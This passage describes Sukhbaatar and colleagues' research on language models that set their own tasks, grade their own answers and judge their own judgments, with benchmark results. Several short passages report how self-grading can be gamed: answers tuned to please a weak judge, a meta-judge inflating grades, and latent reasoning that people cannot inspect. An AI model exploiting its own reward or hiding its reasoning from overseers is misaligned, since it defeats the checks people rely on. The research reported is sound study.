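Sukhbaatar returned to the idea in 2025 with language models that use tools, such as a customer-service program that can look up and change orders. Training these models by trial and error takes many tasks, each with a reliable way to check the result, and having people write them is slow and expensive. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had the model write the tasks and checks itself. Yifei Zhou, a Berkeley student, did the work at FAIR, and the paper lists Sukhbaatar and Xian Li as equal advisers.

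The model first acts as a "challenger", trying out the tools and looking at the data before writing a task in four parts: an instruction, a piece of code that checks the result, an example solution and three failed attempts. A program runs the code and keeps the task only if the example solution passes the check and all three failed attempts fail it. The example solution shows that the check can be passed, and the failed attempts help filter out checks that would accept almost anything. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, only 5.2 percent of the retail tasks passed this filter.

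The model then acts as an "executor" and attempts the surviving tasks. The check gives a reward of 1 or 0, so the group's simple version of REINFORCE amounts to training the model on its own successful attempts. With 800 tasks and 12,000 attempts, the average success rate on existing tests rose from 12.0 to 23.5 percent. An earlier method, in which the model wrote tasks without exploring first and judged the results itself, reached 12.9 percent. When the much larger Llama-3.1-70B demonstrated the tasks, the small model reached 32.2 percent with the new method and 30.1 percent with the earlier one.

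The improvement was very uneven. Success at web browsing rose from 16.2 to 44.9 percent, but success at flight booking rose only from 2.5 to 4.2 percent. Training one model on all four environments worked no better than training a separate model for each, and the models mostly learned to handle the peculiarities of particular tools. Many surviving tasks were still impossible. For example, "Help me return one of my latest orders" doesn't specify which order, and the checking code can't detect the omission. On calculation problems, training on tasks made with human help still worked better.

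Zhou and colleagues cite asymmetric self-play as a forerunner. In both methods, one role explores the environment and sets tasks, and the other learns from them. The example solution does much the same job as Alice's own moves. But Alice trained alongside Bob and got more reward when Bob struggled, whereas the challenger stays fixed and gets no reward, so nothing makes its tasks harder as the executor improves. Alice's tasks were limited to reaching a particular state, but the challenger can set any task that code can check. It also starts with some knowledge of what a customer might ask for, while Alice started with random moves.

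## Language models that judge and improve their own answers

Code can check whether an agent returned the right order, but not whether an explanation of the moon landing suits a six-year-old. For requests like the latter, developers usually have people rank several answers, then train the model towards the ones people preferred. Since 2024 Sukhbaatar has worked on methods in which language models judge the answers instead, sometimes using the model being trained.

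### The argument about superhuman feedback

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people would prefer. They then freeze it and use its scores as the reward for the language model. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that this method has two limits. People's feedback is only as good as their judgment, so a model needs better feedback than people can give if it is to surpass them. A frozen reward model also can't improve along with the language model. They proposed that a single model both write and grade answers, so that its grading could improve during training too.

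The second point needed some correction, since developers can always collect more rankings and retrain the reward model. In the version published at ICML, Yuan and colleagues changed it to say that reward models need more human preference data to improve. In their conference talk, they also gave a more practical reason, which is that people find it harder to read answers carefully enough to rank them as the answers become longer and more specialized. They asked, "How can we continue improving superhuman models?" Sukhbaatar is one of the seven authors who made this argument together. It depends on a model being able to recognize a better answer than it usually writes.

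### The training loop

The group started from Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, and two small sets of data from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. One set contained 3,200 good answers to imitate. The other contained 1,630 examples of grading. People had ranked the answers in it but had not written any grades, so a model trained only on the first set wrote grades with short justifications, and the group kept those that agreed with the human rankings. After training on both sets, the model went through this loop:

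1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the existing ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. It grades every answer out of 5 three times, and the program averages the grades. The instructions give one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a preference pair, unless they tie.
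5. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these pairs, and the loop starts again with the new model.

For each pair, DPO tries to reduce the loss

L = −log σ(β log [π(w)/π_old(w)] − β log [π(l)/π_old(l)])

where π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the new model gives to the winning and losing answers, π_old stands for the model before this round, and β is a constant, here 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.693. If the winner becomes twice as likely and the loser half as likely, it falls to about 0.626. The grades only decide which answer wins, so the method needs no separate reward model.

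The wording of the grading instructions made a large difference. Before the model had seen any grading examples, it ranked 65.1 percent of answer pairs the same way people did if the prompt told it to grade by adding up points. It matched people on only 26.6 percent with an earlier prompt that described the five grades as categories.

### What improved

Yuan and colleagues report three iterations, but the first trained the model on human data alone, so it learned from its own grades only twice. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

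| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After human data only | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
| After one round of self-grading | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

The last model beat Claude 2 and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on this benchmark. Its judging also improved, although the self-grading rounds added no new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues think this happened because the model had become better at following instructions in general. Most of what it learned about judging still came from people. The grading examples from human rankings had raised agreement from 65.1 to 78.7 percent, and the self-grading rounds added only 3 points.

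The answers also more than doubled in length, and judges tend to prefer long answers. Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 prompts themselves without knowing which model had written them, and they too preferred those from the later versions. This is some reassurance, but the test was small and people may also be swayed by length. The model hardly improved at math and logic, which suggests that training mostly improved how it presented knowledge it already had. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary. They had run no safety tests and didn't know whether a model could learn to exploit its own grading, or what would happen after more rounds.

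### Judging the judgments

The loop trains the model to write better answers but does not directly train it to grade them. If the grading doesn't keep up, further rounds will teach the model little, or teach it to write answers that a poor judge scores highly. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues, with Sukhbaatar as last author, gave the same model a third role, the "meta-judge".

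The model writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each answer eleven times. The program picks the answer whose grades vary most, and the model compares its written judgments of that answer two at a time. It compares each pair in both orders because models often favor a text because of its position. A rating system like the one used in chess then ranks the judgments from these comparisons. The best and worst judgments become a preference pair for training the judge, and the grades are used to choose pairs of answers, as before.

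The group also discouraged long answers. The program picks the shortest of the answers with nearly the highest grade as the winner, and the longest of those with nearly the lowest grade as the loser. The group tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, using AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for length and Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
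|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| After training on grading examples | 25.5% | 24.2% |
| Self-rewarding with length control, four rounds | 35.5% | 27.3% |
| Meta-rewarding, four rounds | 39.4% | 29.1% |

Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters on AlpacaEval, so longer answers can't explain the gains there. Only the difference between the last two rows is due to the meta-judge. On Arena-Hard, that difference is 1.8 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points.

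The evidence that the model became a better judge is also weak. After four rounds, GPT-4 agreed with 64.5 percent of the model's choices between its best and worst answers, compared with 64.4 percent for the version without a meta-judge. On pairs selected because GPT-4 consistently picked the same answer, the meta-rewarded model agreed with GPT-4 57.4 percent of the time and the version without a meta-judge 53.0 percent, but the original model had already reached 56.0 percent. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last.

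The meta-judge, whose decisions nobody checked, also became biased toward higher grades. It chose the judgment with the higher grade 63 percent of the time in the first round and 98 percent of the time in the second. After two rounds of judge training, the average grade had risen from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The group trained the judge only in the first two of the four rounds.

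### When the writer and the judge share a mistake

Length bias is easy to correct because a program can measure length, but factual errors are harder to correct. If a model has learned the wrong date for a battle, it may write that date, mark it correct and become more likely to repeat it after training.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a simplified version of self-rewarding in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.3, the wrong answer gets the higher reward, and training makes the model even more likely to give it. Real self-grading is less circular, because a model that writes out its reasons may detect an error in its answer. Rewards based on the model's own probabilities have still worked surprisingly well on reasoning tasks, presumably because a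 model's most likely answer is often right.

The benchmarks have a related weakness because their judges are also language models. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, note that recent research has found significant vulnerabilities in such judges. According to *The Progress Illusion* (2025), judges that use a single reference rank systems well only within particular ranges of ability, even when they seem reliable overall. AlpacaEval 2 may well have this problem because it compares every system with GPT-4 Turbo alone.

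The most informative test is in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), which Sukhbaatar co-wrote with Yuan, Weston and others. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on 3,000 hard math problems without an answer key. The only reward came from a language model that judged the small model's solutions. They then tested the trained model on five math competitions whose answers are easy to check, so the judge's preferences could not inflate the scores.

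| Judge during training | Average test score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% |
| The same 1.7B model | 38.8% |
| The same model, trained to judge its own solutions | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, a much larger model | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge the small model's solutions | 43.4% |

Self-judging clearly helps a little. But training the small model as a judge hardly changed its accuracy at judging and did not improve its solutions, even though an even stronger model supplied the training labels. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the judge needs to be considerably more capable than the writer. If this also holds for the largest models, it is a serious problem for the 2024 argument, because the most capable model would have no stronger judge to learn from. A result for a model with 1.7 billion weights is not enough to show that it does, and on open-ended requests the same model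 improved about as much with its own judgments as with those of a leading reward model.

They also found that the large judge helped most after training on solutions by the model it was going to judge. When it trained on other models' solutions, it produced worse results than with no training. A judge evidently needs to fit the model it is judging, which supports the 2024 argument by giving one reason to distrust a reward model that stays frozen while the writer changes.

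### Learning from correct answers, and reasoning without words

For math, a model can learn from an answer key instead of its own judgments. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B Chat write 30 step-by-step solutions to each training problem, then paired solutions that reached the correct final answer with ones that didn't. The paper marks Sukhbaatar and Weston as equal contributors. The group added a term to DPO that directly raises the probability of the correct solution in each pair, because plain DPO can widen the gap between two solutions while making both less likely. After one round, accuracy on GSM8K was 73.1 percent with the extra term and 61.8 percent without it. Four rounds raised accuracy from 55.6 to 81.6 percent, though the last added only half a point. The method doesn't check the reasoning, so training still favors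 a solution with a faulty step if its final answer is right.

Coconut is a 2024 method that Sukhbaatar developed with Shibo Hao and others. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the model reasons in continuous vectors instead of words. CommNet had made a similar change to the messages between agents, with a similar drawback. People can't read the vectors to find the step where the reasoning goes wrong, as they could with a written solution. A language model that judges written text can't either, so it would have only the final answer to grade.

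### Judging during pretraining

By 2026 Sukhbaatar and his colleagues were also using judges much earlier in training. Tan and colleagues cut raw text into pieces of 128 tokens and had a model with 1.4 billion weights write up to 16 continuations of the preceding text. A finished model judged the continuations, and they used DPO to train the smaller model on the best and worst. The finished model could also rewrite the original text, for example by continuing an abusive passage in a harmless way, so that the smaller model would learn to do the same. But the main results came from judging without rewriting.

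In one run, the average factuality score rose from 42.3 to 57.6, and in another, the average safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, judged the continuations in the factuality run and also graded most of the factuality tests, so part of the factuality gain may come from matching what that model scores highly. But scores also rose on two multiple-choice tests of truthfulness that need no judge, from 22.4 to 27.7 and from 35.9 to 42.5.

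Tan and colleagues call this self-improvement because they imagine each generation of models helping to train the next. In the experiments, though, the teachers were fixed and much larger, with 8 billion weights or more, so this is not self-improvement in the strict sense. The judge was still essential, because when the small model trained on single continuations of its own without one, its output degenerated into meaningless strings of words and symbols. That model's safety score of 99.5 was the highest in the comparison, but only because meaningless text rarely contains anything unsafe.

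The group also taught models to judge their own text just after writing it. The 1.4-billion-parameter model learned this from a teacher's judgments. When it chose among eight of its own continuations, 98.2 percent of its choices were safe, compared with 99.4 percent when GPT-OSS-120B chose. The training examples had to balance safe and unsafe text, or the model learned to give the same verdict every time. For math, training rewarded the model when its verdict on a solution matched a rule-based check. Together with the earlier training stages, this raised average accuracy on four math tests by 4.7 points.

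Checking an answer can be difficult even with an answer key. The March 2026 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues is mainly about problems whose answers are equations, matrices, sets and similar objects. These are harder than multiple-choice problems, where a model can work backwards from the options. When the group removed the options from a set of math and engineering questions, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1 to 62.9 percent, and that of the large open model Qwen3-235B fell from 69.3 to 55.6 percent.

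These answers are also harder to grade, because two correct formulas can look different. The group collected 168 cases in which a standard rule-based checker and o3 disagreed about whether an answer was correct, and had people decide. The people sided with o3 in 94 percent of them. A small language model built for checking answers agreed with the people in 83 percent of the same cases, but when the group used it to reward a 4-billion-weight model during training, that model's average score across all the tests fell from 13.3 to 9.5 percent. With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, which agreed with the people in 95 percent of cases, the score rose to 31.8 percent.
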